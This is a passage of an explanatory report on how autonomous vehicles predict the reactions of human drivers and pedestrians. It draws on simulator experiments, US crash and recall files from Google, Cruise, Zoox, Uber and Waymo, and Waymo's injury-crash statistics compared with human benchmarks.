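The driver checks safety separately from this formula, by comparing their own plan with their belief about where the other car will be. That belief is a spread of possible positions at several future moments, and the driver updates it from the other car's movement. The perceived risk is the probability that the two cars will occupy the same space.

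The first version of the model centres its belief about the other car's future position on where the car would be if it kept its present speed. The spread depends on how far the car could get by accelerating or braking as hard as possible. At 10 m/s, with a limit of 2.5 m/s², the car should cover about 40 m in four seconds, give or take 20 m. The model treats those 20 m as three standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 6.7 m.

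Suppose both cars are 4.5 m long and due at the merge point in four seconds. Comparing only their distances along the track gives these risks:

| The driver's plan | Position relative to the other car's expected position | Perceived risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | Level | 50% |
| Brake at 1 m/s² | 8 m behind | 27% |
| Brake at 2 m/s² | 16 m behind | 4% |

A driver who accepts a risk of up to 30% would brake at slightly less than 1 m/s² rather than keep searching for the best possible plan. A driver who accepts 60% would hold their speed. If these two met, the cautious driver would slow down, which would reduce the risk for both, and the other would never need to act. This would explain why often only one person in a pair acted.

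When the risk gets too high, drivers start from their existing plan and change it as little as they can. A driver who is already braking first considers braking harder, and considers accelerating only if that isn't enough. In the later version, drivers return to normal driving once the risk has stayed below a lower threshold for a while. Both thresholds shift with the cars' positions, so the driver behind has more reason to act.

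The model therefore drops three of the simplifications described earlier. Its drivers settle for a plan that is good enough, infer each other's intentions only from movement, and influence each other. Each driver needs to know only where the other car is likely to go, not what the other driver wants.

Siebinga and colleagues fitted risk thresholds to each of the 18 participants and then simulated all 990 merges.

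| | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 28 | 29 |
| Average gap at the merge point | 4.5 m | 4.8 m |

The model also reproduced the steady stretches of acceleration, the uneven sharing of effort and, for the most part, who went first. It was less accurate at predicting the gap a particular pair would leave in a particular condition, overestimating some small gaps and underestimating some large ones. In a few merges the simulated drivers misunderstood each other so badly that one stopped completely, which no human driver did.

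The model describes the experiment well, but the researchers fitted and evaluated it on the same merges, so the results don't show whether it can predict new ones. They also set ten other parameters by hand. A model with rational drivers and as many adjustable parameters might fit well too.

Adding communication to a driver model may improve it even if the modelled drivers remain close to rational. *Pride and Prejudice* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) models drivers as roughly maximising a reward, and adds rewards for showing their intentions and for learning about the other driver. On recorded traffic, these additions reduced prediction errors for mandatory lane changes by up to 20% compared with a version without communication. Learning about the other driver contributed more than showing intentions.

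### Pedestrians who change their minds

Varga and colleagues wanted participants to influence the AV freely, without scripted moves. They projected a street onto the wall of an 8 by 4 m room and tracked each person's position as they walked towards the road. Participants, aged 47 on average, used a joystick to show how strongly they intended to cross, from 0 to 1. Of the 25 people who took part, 24 provided the ratings used, because one couldn't remember which controller was which.

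The researchers compared three controllers. The non-interactive one stopped whenever someone was close to the road and the car was near enough, then waited for a set time whatever the person intended. A rule-based controller also read the joystick, and gave way if the intention to cross was strong. The interaction-aware controller predicted how the pedestrian would respond to the car's movement, using

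predicted walking speed = normal walking speed / (1 + e^(c − m)).

In this formula, m is the time until the car arrives minus the time the pedestrian needs to reach the car's path, and c measures how cautious the pedestrian is. With a normal walking speed of 1.4 m/s and c set to 2, the predicted speed is 1.2 m/s when m is four seconds. When m is zero, it falls to 0.17 m/s, so the controller predicts that the pedestrian will almost stand still. If the car slows down, m increases and the model predicts that the pedestrian will start to walk.

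To resolve standoffs, the controller also multiplies a pedestrian's stated intention to cross by 0.9 for each unit of time they stand still at the roadside. If the unit is one second, a full intention to cross counts as 0.59 after five seconds and 0.35 after ten, so the car becomes increasingly likely to proceed. Once the pedestrian steps into the car's path, the controller applies the full safety distance again.

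Varga and colleagues told participants whether to cross or wait, and whether to do so straight away or after hesitating, but let them choose the timing and distances. The objective results came from the hesitant versions, in which people appeared to change their minds.

| Controller | Time when the person hesitated, then crossed | Time when the person hesitated, then waited | Average rating out of 15 | First choice of |
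|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-interactive | 28.5 s | 29.7 s | 7.0 | 5 |
| Rule-based | 18.9 s | 16.1 s | 11.0 | 14 |
| Interaction-aware | 27.5 s | 17.2 s | 10.0 | 5 |

Participants rated the interaction-aware controller higher than the non-interactive one, but no more of them chose it as their favourite. When pedestrians hesitated and then crossed, it saved only a second on average. Some of these encounters took extremely long, mostly because the pedestrian hesitated halfway across and the car kept changing its speed. Some participants who preferred the slow, cautious controller said it made them feel safest.

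The rule-based controller did at least as well as the interaction-aware one. The two did not differ significantly in time or rating, and many participants couldn't tell them apart. The researchers tuned both controllers in the same way and gave both a perfect signal of the pedestrian's intention. For one pedestrian at a simple crossing, knowing whether the person wants to cross seems to matter much more than calculating how they will react. Varga and colleagues suggest that prediction will be more useful in complex scenes, which this experiment didn't test.

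They also report that the two controllers that infer intentions left smaller safety margins, though one of their measures exaggerates the difference. It divides the distance between car and pedestrian by the car's speed, using a minimum speed of 0.05 m/s, so a car stopped 3 m away counts as 60 seconds from a collision. The non-interactive car's average of about 42 seconds, compared with 8 for the others, largely reflects how long it stood still.

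### Mapping a driver's response

In *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles*, Yang, Chang and colleagues (2025) varied the AV's willingness to yield and observed how drivers reacted. Fifty people from New York City, aged 27 on average, drove through four kinds of intersection in virtual reality. Both roads had yield signs, and the AV matched each person's speed so the two cars arrived at about the same time.

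Each participant encountered three kinds of AV at every intersection: one that always slowed to yield, one that never yielded, and one that adapted to the driver. A neural network trained on encounters between pairs of human drivers determined when the adaptive AV crossed. All three AVs used the IDM to control their speed, but not to decide whether to yield. Participants felt less stress and hesitated less with the adaptive AV than with the other two.

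Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, used the same drives to work out how people's use of the pedals depended on the AV. A response map is a rule that takes the recent movements of both cars and gives the driver's next action. Theirs is a weighted sum:

pedal input = weights × own recent positions + weights × AV's recent positions + constant.

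The input runs from −1 for full braking to 1 for full acceleration. The rule uses three seconds of movement and leaves half a second for the driver to react. It only describes what people did, whereas a best-response model assumes that the driver is pursuing a goal and choosing the best action.

The number of encounters in which the person crossed first gives the clearest measure of the AV's effect.

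| AV behaviour | Encounters | Person crossed first |
|---|---|---|
| Never yields | 195 | 5% |
| Adapts to the driver | 200 | 58% |
| Always slows to yield | 199 | 76% |

Even when the AV always slowed, about a quarter of drivers let it go first. It crept towards the intersection rather than waiting indefinitely, so a driver who hesitated long enough lost the chance to go ahead. With the adaptive AV, people crossed first more often when they had the right of way (69% of encounters) than when the AV had it (45%).

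The maps show how people drove before reaching these outcomes. In one left-turn scenario where the AV went first, drivers braked near the yielding and adaptive AVs but accelerated behind the one that never yielded, because it would soon be out of the way. When both cars were turning left from opposite directions, people accelerated earlier with the yielding AV, then braked, then accelerated again. A forecast that ignored the AV's driving style would not have distinguished these reactions.

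Broaddus and colleagues call the differences significant, but they show them by comparing maps rather than with a statistical test. They also report that the average squared error was below 1, out of a possible 4, in all 31 groups of drives. This threshold is easy to meet, because a rule that always predicted no pedal input would never have an error above 1. Most groups had errors well below 1, and the two highest were about 0.6.

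Some groups contained fewer than ten drives, which is very little data for fitting a rule with about 240 weights. The researchers also fitted separate maps depending on who crossed first, which an AV approaching an intersection does not yet know. The maps can describe how a person behaves while yielding to the AV, but the AV can't use them to predict whether that person will yield.

### Do people treat AVs differently?

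People might also react to a car being automated, however it drives. TRL, a British transport research organisation, warned that drivers may change their behaviour if they know that AVs avoid risks. Li and colleagues, citing earlier research, add that drivers may exploit this caution, as game theory predicts.

Scarì and colleagues summarise several field and simulator experiments in which people followed AVs more closely, accepted shorter gaps or felt more comfortable around them, often because they trusted the AVs' abilities or expected them to be predictable. A short gap could therefore reflect either trust or exploitation. The two might be easier to tell apart where drivers gain nothing by being close, because they would have no reason to exploit the AV but might still leave a short gap out of trust.

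Of the 13 participants who noticed a difference between the cars, seven said they responded cautiously, for instance by keeping a larger distance, while five said they took the initiative, for instance by speeding up to get ahead. Since they believed that a person was driving every car, they must have been reacting to how the AV drove, not to the fact that it was automated.

Researchers can study the effect of labelling a car as automated by changing only what participants believe about it. In "Wizard of Oz" experiments, a hidden person drives a car that appears to be automated. In the reverse version, participants believe that a pre-programmed car has a human driver. Scarì and colleagues note that neither design exposes participants to real AV behaviour. None of the findings above shows that drivers are less considerate towards a car simply because it is automated.

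Whether a driver closes the gap out of trust or to take advantage may not matter much for planning. It matters more if the designers want to change that behaviour, because a more assertive AV might discourage exploitation but could also be harder to trust.

### Driving without danger

Simulators probably distort people's sense of risk more than anything else. In the merging experiment by Siebinga and colleagues, participants had to wait 20 seconds after a collision, and 2.8% of merges ended in one. At that rate, a commuter who merged ten times a day would crash about twice a week. Participants may have taken more risks because they couldn't get hurt, or judged the merge badly because they saw it from above. Either way, the risk thresholds that fit their behaviour are probably too high for real drivers, and a planner that used them might predict that people will tolerate merges that would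 alarm them on a motorway.

Virtual reality restores the driver's view but creates other problems. Six of the 56 people that Yang and colleagues recruited dropped out because of motion sickness, and Scarì and colleagues suspect that tired participants turned their heads less towards the end. Yang and colleagues accept that simulated driving may differ from real driving, but argue that researchers can still compare the effects of different AV behaviours. The comparison is valid only if the simulator distorts people's responses to each behaviour by about the same amount. It may not, since a car that never yields would probably frighten people far more on a real road than in a simulator, while one that always yields might feel much the same in both.

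Measured gaps, braking and collision rates therefore transfer poorly to the road. The evidence against some simplifications depends less on how dangerous the situation felt. Participants changed their driving in response to the AV, which contradicts the assumption that people ignore it. They held one acceleration and then switched to another instead of optimising continuously, and Siebinga and colleagues report the same pattern in real driving. They also couldn't always tell what an AV was about to do, even after meeting it many times, and real danger would be unlikely to make this easier.

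## Crashes and recalls traced to wrong predictions

Crash files link a few collisions on public roads to specific wrong predictions. Eight US cases, from crashes between 2016 and 2025, are detailed enough to examine. In some, the AV wrongly predicted how a driver would respond to it. In others, a better model of human reactions would not have helped, because the software wrongly predicted how a vehicle would move or failed to keep track of a person.

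### Who writes the files

Six of the eight cases led to recalls. A company that finds a safety defect has to report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. For robotaxis, a recall usually means a software update rather than a workshop repair, and in all six cases the company had installed the update before filing the report. A recall covers every vehicle that ran the faulty software, so the number of vehicles recalled is a poor measure of how often the software failed.

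Companies write these recall reports themselves, sometimes reluctantly. Cruise, a robotaxi company backed by General Motors, said in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2022) that it was filing in deference to NHTSA. In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2024), Cruise said it disagreed with the agency's conclusion. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told NHTSA that its braking problem was not a defect, then filed as well. Whether a wrong prediction leads to a recall therefore depends partly on how hard NHTSA presses.

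The files also leave out near misses, because companies must report certain crashes to NHTSA but not every merge that forces another driver to brake. The freezing robot problem hardly appears in them for the same reason.

Google described its 2016 crash in a report to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses AVs in the state. Uber's fatal 2018 crash is documented in the most detail because the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, investigated it.

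| Crash | What the software predicted | What happened | Vehicles covered | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Mountain View, 14 February 2016 | A bus would let the car in | The bus kept going and the car hit its side; no injuries | No recall | Software less likely to predict that large vehicles will yield |
| Cruise, 3 June 2022 | An oncoming car would turn right | It went straight on and hit the AV | 80 | 6 July 2022 |
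| Zoox, Las Vegas, 8 April 2025 | A car creeping out of a driveway would keep going | It stopped to yield and the AV hit it; no injuries | 270 | 17 April 2025 |
| Cruise, San Francisco, 23 March 2023 | An articulated bus would keep moving | It slowed and the AV ran into the back of it | 300 | 25 March 2023 |
| Waymo, Phoenix, 11 December 2023 | The wrong path for a towed pickup truck | Two AVs hit it, minutes apart; no injuries | 444 | 20 December 2023 to 12 January 2024 |
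| Uber, Tempe, 18 March 2018 | A pedestrian would stay still or move along the next lane | She walked across the road and the AV killed her | No recall | Software keeps tracking history and brakes harder in emergencies |
| Zoox, Las Vegas and San Francisco, April 2024 | In one crash, a collision with a motorcycle | AVs braked hard and motorcycles ran into them; both riders injured | 258 investigated | 30 July and 7 November 2024 |
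| Cruise, June 2021 to October 2023 | Sometimes, the wrong path for a road user close behind | AVs braked hard; eight possibly related collisions | 1,194 | Updates up to May 2024 |

### Drivers who did not do as predicted

Google's test car, a Lexus, was about to turn right from a wide lane when it came to sandbags around a storm drain. To get past them, it had to move left within the lane, where a city bus was approaching from behind. Google reported that both the car and its test driver had predicted that the bus would slow or let the car continue (Shepardson, 2016, *Google Self-Driving Car Hits Bus in California Crash*). About three seconds after the test driver saw the bus, the left front of the car struck the side of the bus. The car was moving at less than 2 mph and the bus at about 15 mph, according to the report as quoted by Live Science.

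Assuming the bus held that speed (6.7 m/s), it was about 20 m away three seconds before the crash. Braking at 2 m/s² would have stopped it in about 11 m, so the bus driver could easily have let the car in. The software wrongly predicted that the driver would do so. In a monthly report quoted by Claims Journal, Google wrote that it could imagine the bus driver had assumed the car would stay put.

This crash was a real failure of interaction of the kind theory warns about, because the software wrongly predicted that the other driver would yield. It seems to have relied on a single forecast, which also assumed that the other driver understood the car was about to pull out. That driver may not have understood this. But the test driver made the same prediction as the software, so the crash isn't evidence that a person would have judged the situation better.

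Frequent replanning should have helped. A bus braking at 2 m/s² loses 2 m/s in the first second, so a steady speed is soon evidence that the bus isn't yielding. At less than 2 mph, a car can stop within centimetres once its brakes are on. Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, said that the car had started to pull out and "there was some momentum involved", according to Valvur (2016), in *Google self-driving car 'collided' with bus*, but momentum explains little at that speed.

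Google responded by making its software less likely to predict that buses and other large vehicles will yield. This changes the car's starting prediction, but doesn't necessarily help it detect sooner that a particular driver isn't slowing down.

In 2022, a Cruise AV crashed while turning left across oncoming traffic. A car was approaching at about 40 mph in a lane for buses and right turns, where the limit was 25 mph. Cruise's software predicted that the car would turn right, into the AV's path, and an emergency function braked hard to avoid a frontal collision. The car then left the turning lane, went straight through the intersection and hit the AV's right rear.

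Cruise defended the prediction as reasonable because the car was in a turning lane, and quoted a police report that put most of the blame on the other driver. But the car's speed made a right turn less likely. On a bend with a radius of 10 m, a car cornering at 4 m/s² can do only about 6 m/s, or 14 mph, so the driver would have had to brake very hard before turning. Cruise doesn't mention any braking, or how far away the car was when the software made its prediction. Software that used speed as well as lane would probably have rated the turn as less likely.

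The software wrongly predicted what the driver intended to do. The AV had just stopped in the intersection, and the driver may have swerved to avoid it. If so, the AV's braking helped cause the movement that its software failed to predict. Cruise describes the change of path as sudden but doesn't give a reason for it.

This is the only one of the eight cases for which the company gave a rate. Cruise counted one such crash in 123,560 driverless left turns of this kind. Because the rate is based on a single crash, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 22,000 turns to one in five million.

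The Zoox crash in Las Vegas is the clearest example of an AV misjudging a driver who was reacting to it. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) attributes the crash to an "inaccurately confident prediction" about a car that edges out of a driveway and then stops. Shepardson reports that the empty robotaxi slowed and steered right because its software predicted that the car would proceed. The driver had instead stopped in the shoulder lane to let the robotaxi pass. The robotaxi braked hard but hit the car.

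The robotaxi presumably steered right to pass behind the car as it pulled out, but the driver stopped, so the manoeuvre took the robotaxi towards the car. Drivers creep forward both when they are about to go and when they are checking whether they can, so creeping alone is weak evidence of what they will do next. The approaching robotaxi gave this driver a good reason to stop, which a forecast would miss if it left out how people respond to the AV.

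Google's software wrongly predicted that a driver would yield, while Zoox's wrongly predicted that a driver wouldn't. Google's fix made its software treat yielding as less likely, which would not have prevented Zoox's crash in Las Vegas and might have made one like it more likely. In both crashes, the AV chose a path that was safe only if one prediction was right. Bouzidi and colleagues found in simulation that planners do better when they prepare for several possible paths and delay committing to one.

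Zoox found in simulation that the fault led to a crash only above 40 mph. Stopping distance probably explains this. A car braking at 8 m/s² stops in about 11 m from 30 mph, but needs about 25 m from 45 mph. A slower robotaxi can make the same wrong prediction and still brake in time once it detects the other car stopping. Two days after the crash, Zoox resumed driverless operation where the maximum speed was below 40 mph, while it worked on the software.

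### Vehicles that moved in unusual ways

In the San Francisco crash, an articulated bus, which has two sections connected by a flexible joint, pulled out from a stop ahead of a Cruise AV. The AV's sensors initially detected both sections, but as the bus moved into the lane, the rear section hid the front one. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), when the bus then slowed, the software still calculated that the hidden front section was moving forward and that the rear would follow it, so the AV braked too late.

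Such a mistake quickly becomes impossible to correct. In an example with invented numbers, the bus and the AV are both travelling at 8 m/s, 10 m apart, when the bus starts braking at 2 m/s². The bus travels another 16 m before it stops, so the AV has 26 m in which to stop.

| AV starts to brake | Distance left | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 26 m | 1.2 m/s² |
| After 2 s | 10 m | 3.2 m/s² |
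| After 3 s | 2 m | 16 m/s² |

An ordinary car-following rule such as the IDM, applied to the visible back of the bus, would have been enough here. It would have made the AV start braking as the gap closed, without predicting the bus driver's intentions or response to the AV.

Waymo's crashes in Phoenix also resulted from a wrong prediction of motion. A tow truck was driving straight along a central turning lane, where it should not have been, towing a pickup truck that faced backwards and stuck out at an angle into the next lane. A Waymo AV in that lane approached from behind and hit the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later another Waymo AV hit the same pickup.

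Waymo stated in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) that its software could incorrectly predict the motion of a vehicle towed at a persistent angle, but it didn't describe the incorrect path. A plausible explanation is that the software predicted the towed pickup would move in the direction it was pointing, as vehicles nearly always do, and leave the lane. The pickup's measured speed and direction of travel would have been a better basis for the prediction.

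Both collisions were at low relative speed. The repetition is more worrying than the damage, because two AVs with the same software will probably misjudge a strange load in the same way, while two human drivers probably would not. However, Waymo could correct the mistake in all 444 vehicles with one update.

### Losing track of a pedestrian

An Uber test car was travelling at about 45 mph at night in Tempe, Arizona, when its sensors first detected Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. It was still travelling at about 39 mph when it struck her. NTSB investigators used the car's data to reconstruct how the software had classified her and where it had predicted she would go.

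| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
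| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors had detected her in plenty of time. But each time the software changed her classification, it discarded the record of where she had been. Without that record it couldn't tell that she was moving, so it often treated her as stationary. When it kept the same classification for long enough, it assumed her goal was to travel along the traffic lane, as a vehicle or bicycle there usually would.

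The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it might not have predicted that she would cross, because it assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could predict that such a person would cross only from their observed speed, after detecting them continuously as a pedestrian. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet (116 m) away, and signs directed people to use it. However, the central reservation had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, which the city replaced with rocks after the crash.

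A straight-line forecast would have been enough if the software had kept the pedestrian's earlier positions. At a typical 1.4 m/s, a person walks about 5.5 m in 3.9 seconds, more than the width of a lane there. The car was still about 48 m away 2.5 seconds before impact, and it could have stopped in about 42 m even within the system's limits on how hard it braked and how quickly the braking could build up.

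By 1.2 seconds before impact, the software correctly predicted that the pedestrian would be in the car's lane. It then waited one second before braking, a delay Uber had designed to avoid extreme reactions to false alarms. Uber relied on the operator to intervene, but the operator had been streaming a television show on a phone and was looking down. When the delay ended, the system began only a gradual slowdown, because its design did not allow emergency braking just to make a crash less severe. The car was still travelling at 39 mph when the operator took the wheel, 0.02 seconds before impact.

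This crash is weak evidence about interaction because it was a failure of perception, tracking and system design. The software failed to predict that Herzberg, who was walking across the road, would keep walking. It didn't misjudge how she would respond to the car. NTSB investigators also found that Uber's poor safety culture and its decision to use one operator instead of two had contributed.

After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it keeps an object's tracking history when the classification changes, and brakes as hard as its limits allow even when it can't avoid a collision. Uber also put a second operator back in the car. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. The estimate is Uber's own, but it is plausible because the radar first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before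 impact.

### Braking and the road user behind

Cautious driving can injure people when it involves sudden braking, although in the theory section's merging example it only lost time. On 24 April 2024, a Zoox test vehicle in Las Vegas braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcycle that was accelerating to overtake hit it from behind. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcycle riding between lanes came up quickly behind another Zoox vehicle and moved across from left to right. Zoox wrote that its software "incorrectly anticipated a collision" and again braked too hard. Both crashes injured the motorcyclist, according to Shepardson.

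The harder an AV brakes, the more room the person behind needs to avoid hitting it. Suppose an AV and a motorcycle behind it are both travelling at 13 m/s (about 30 mph), and the rider takes one second to react and then brakes at 8 m/s². If the AV brakes at 3 m/s², the rider needs a gap of about 2.4 m to avoid a collision. If it brakes at 8 m/s², the rider needs 13 m. Braking hard for a nonexistent hazard may therefore put the AV at risk of being hit from behind.

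Only the San Francisco crash clearly involved a wrong prediction about the rider. In Las Vegas, the AV reacted too strongly to the cyclist. A planner that took the rider's likely response into account might have braked more gently in both cases, but Zoox doesn't say whether its software accounted for traffic behind the vehicle when choosing how hard to brake.

Cruise's braking problem also had more than one possible cause. Cruise lists three: a wrong prediction about someone following closely, poorer sensor readings at very short range, and an apparent danger ahead unrelated to the road user behind. It doesn't divide the eight collisions among these causes, so anywhere from none to all eight could have resulted from a wrong prediction. Cruise also gave NHTSA data indicating that its AVs braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers do.

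NHTSA pressed both companies to file recalls even though other road users had run into the AVs. nuPlan doesn't penalise such crashes, so a planner could score well on it while braking in a way that leads to a recall.

### Would a simpler forecast have done better?

A constant-velocity forecast would probably have been more accurate in five of the eight cases. It would have predicted that the bus in the Google crash would continue at 15 mph and that the speeding car in the Cruise crash would go straight through the intersection. Applied to the sensor measurements, it would also have followed the slowing rear of the articulated bus, the actual path of the towed pickup and Herzberg's walk across the road. In each of these cases, the software departed from the observed movement because it added an assumption about courtesy, lane markings, hidden parts of a vehicle, the direction a vehicle faces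 or how a type of object usually behaves.

| Case | What the software got wrong | Simplification involved | Constant velocity closer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and the bus | Reaction to the AV | Driver knows the AV's plan; one forecast treated as certain | Yes |
| Cruise's left turn | Intention, perhaps also reaction | One forecast treated as certain | Probably |
| Zoox in Las Vegas | Reaction to the AV | Driver does not react; one forecast treated as certain | Only once the car had stopped |
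| Cruise and the articulated bus | Motion | None about reactions | Probably |
| Waymo and the pickup | Motion | None about reactions | Probably |
| Uber in Tempe | Classification and tracking | None about reactions; unknown objects treated as stationary | Yes, with tracking history |
| Zoox's hard braking | Motion of a motorcycle, and response to a cyclist | Effect of braking on those behind, perhaps | Unclear |
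| Cruise's hard braking | Several things | Effect of braking on those behind, perhaps | Unclear |

The third column is inferred from short descriptions, because none of the companies published its planner's calculations. The most common simplification in the first three cases is treating one forecast as certain. This agrees with simulations by Wang and colleagues, in which relying on a single best estimate caused by far the most collisions.

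These cases don't show that predicting constant velocity is safer overall. The software involved used more elaborate forecasts, so the files include crashes those forecasts caused but not the ones they prevented. A more accurate forecast might also have caused a different problem. Google's car, for example, might have waited behind the sandbags until the road was empty.

The cases suggest that more detailed assumptions about people are not always an improvement, because an assumption that is right for most drivers can override direct evidence about the driver in front of the AV. The cases also give little support to the claim that deployed AVs crash mainly because their models of human reactions are too simple. Reactions were clearly decisive in only two of the eight cases, and nobody was hurt in either.

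### Waymo, school buses, closed lanes and police officers

By contrast, most of Waymo's recent recalls concern rules and instructions. An AV can break a rule even when it correctly predicts how everyone will move.

| Problem | Known events | Vehicles | Recall filed | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | 12 citations, September to November 2025 | 3,067 | 10 December 2025 | 5 to 17 November 2025 |
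| Entering freeway construction zones | 13 entries, April and May 2026 | 3,871 | 2 July 2026 | 16 to 29 June 2026 |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | 11 incidents, October and November 2026 | 4,488 | 19 November 2026 | None yet; freeway driving suspended |
| Officers directing traffic | One collision | 4,488 | 19 November 2026 | 6 November 2026 |

Drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and stay stopped, so following the rule normally requires no prediction. Waymo's cars stopped or slowed for the bus but sometimes drove on too early. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company had designed its cars to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 it changed how the software predicts what others intend to do. After that change, the software sometimes determined that the car was blocking the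 school bus, and the car moved off to get out of the way.

This failure involved inferring a person's intentions, although obeying the rule did not require that. The car made a dangerous move to clear the way, whereas a planner with no model of the bus driver's intentions would have stayed where it was. Waymo's fix gives staying stopped priority over clearing the way.

NHTSA began its investigation after a media report that a Waymo car had come out of a side street, passed in front of a stopped school bus near children who were getting off, and turned left around it. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) defined the signs and signals on a school bus as traffic control devices, alongside ordinary road signs. But the agency also asked Waymo for the paths its software had predicted for other road users, which would help distinguish a failure to obey the signals from a wrong prediction.

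Waymo's explanation may be incomplete. The school district in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 illegal passes in the 2025–26 school year, including one moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, according to The Robot Report. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new query into whether the fix had worked. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). If so, either the fix failed or the passes had other causes.

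NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board are also investigating a Waymo car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026. That crash can't be classified as a failure of interaction, prediction or perception until investigators establish what the software detected and predicted.

The freeway incidents had much less to do with other road users. In April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the incidents to software that failed to recognise construction zones, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Waymo doesn't identify those hazards, which may have included other vehicles. It updated the software and resumed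 freeway driving on 25 June.

After the fix, eight more incidents occurred between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo had updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, according to the recall notice cited in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) dates the last three incidents to 5 November. The later date fits better with KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November, which places them in the previous week.

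California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, and the company then suspended freeway rides in all its markets, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries when its cars entered closed lanes, but the DMV considered the incidents an imminent hazard because people were working there. Recognising cones and signs would have kept the cars out, whatever the software predicted about other drivers.

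*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV also cited an incident on Highway 280, where a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. The car briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it, according to Rivers. This incident does involve reading people, because a constant-speed forecast could have predicted exactly where the police vehicles would be without accounting for why they were driving slowly. In Markkula and colleagues' terms, the officers' movement was a request to the drivers behind them, but the Waymo car seems to have treated the police vehicles as slow traffic to overtake.

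Waymo's recall over officers directing traffic involved a more explicit request, made by hand signal. According to Claims Journal, it followed a collision in which a Waymo car had been following an officer's directions until something temporarily hid the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. If the car moved off because it could no longer see the officer, the software needed to retain the instruction rather than predict anyone's reaction. Cruise's software made the opposite mistake with the articulated bus by relying on the earlier motion of a section it could no longer see.

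## Automated cars observed in everyday traffic

Fleet data relate crashes to miles driven, so they can put the mistakes described in recall files in proportion. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

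### Injury crashes per mile

Waymo takes its human benchmark from police-reported crashes and state mileage data for the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways, gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most, and raises the count of injury crashes to include the estimated 32% that people never report. The resulting benchmark for human drivers is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 0.67 for Waymo's cars. Both figures count crashes regardless of who caused them.

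| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Following an earlier crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
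| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

The intersection figure matters most for models of other road users, because drivers there must constantly judge who will yield. An AV that often wrongly expected others to yield would be unlikely to have 15 injury crashes where people would have had about 404. This is the strongest evidence that the models in deployed AVs are good enough for most everyday encounters. The comparison excludes freeways, so this evidence doesn't cover motorway merges.

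*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), Waymo's latest peer-reviewed comparison, covers the first 56.7 million miles. According to Human Progress, it found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human benchmarks.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, did its own study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). IIHS researchers read the companies' descriptions of AV crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. This was 68% lower than the human drivers' rate of 4.06. Because there were only 64 crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 76%.

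According to Auto Service World, the IIHS study found 0.28 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers. That is an 81% reduction, almost the same as Waymo's 82%, although Waymo counts more than twice as many injury crashes for both its cars and human drivers. The IIHS researchers were stricter about which injuries would have led to a police report, and they didn't add unreported human crashes. The percentage seems fairly unaffected by these differences in method.

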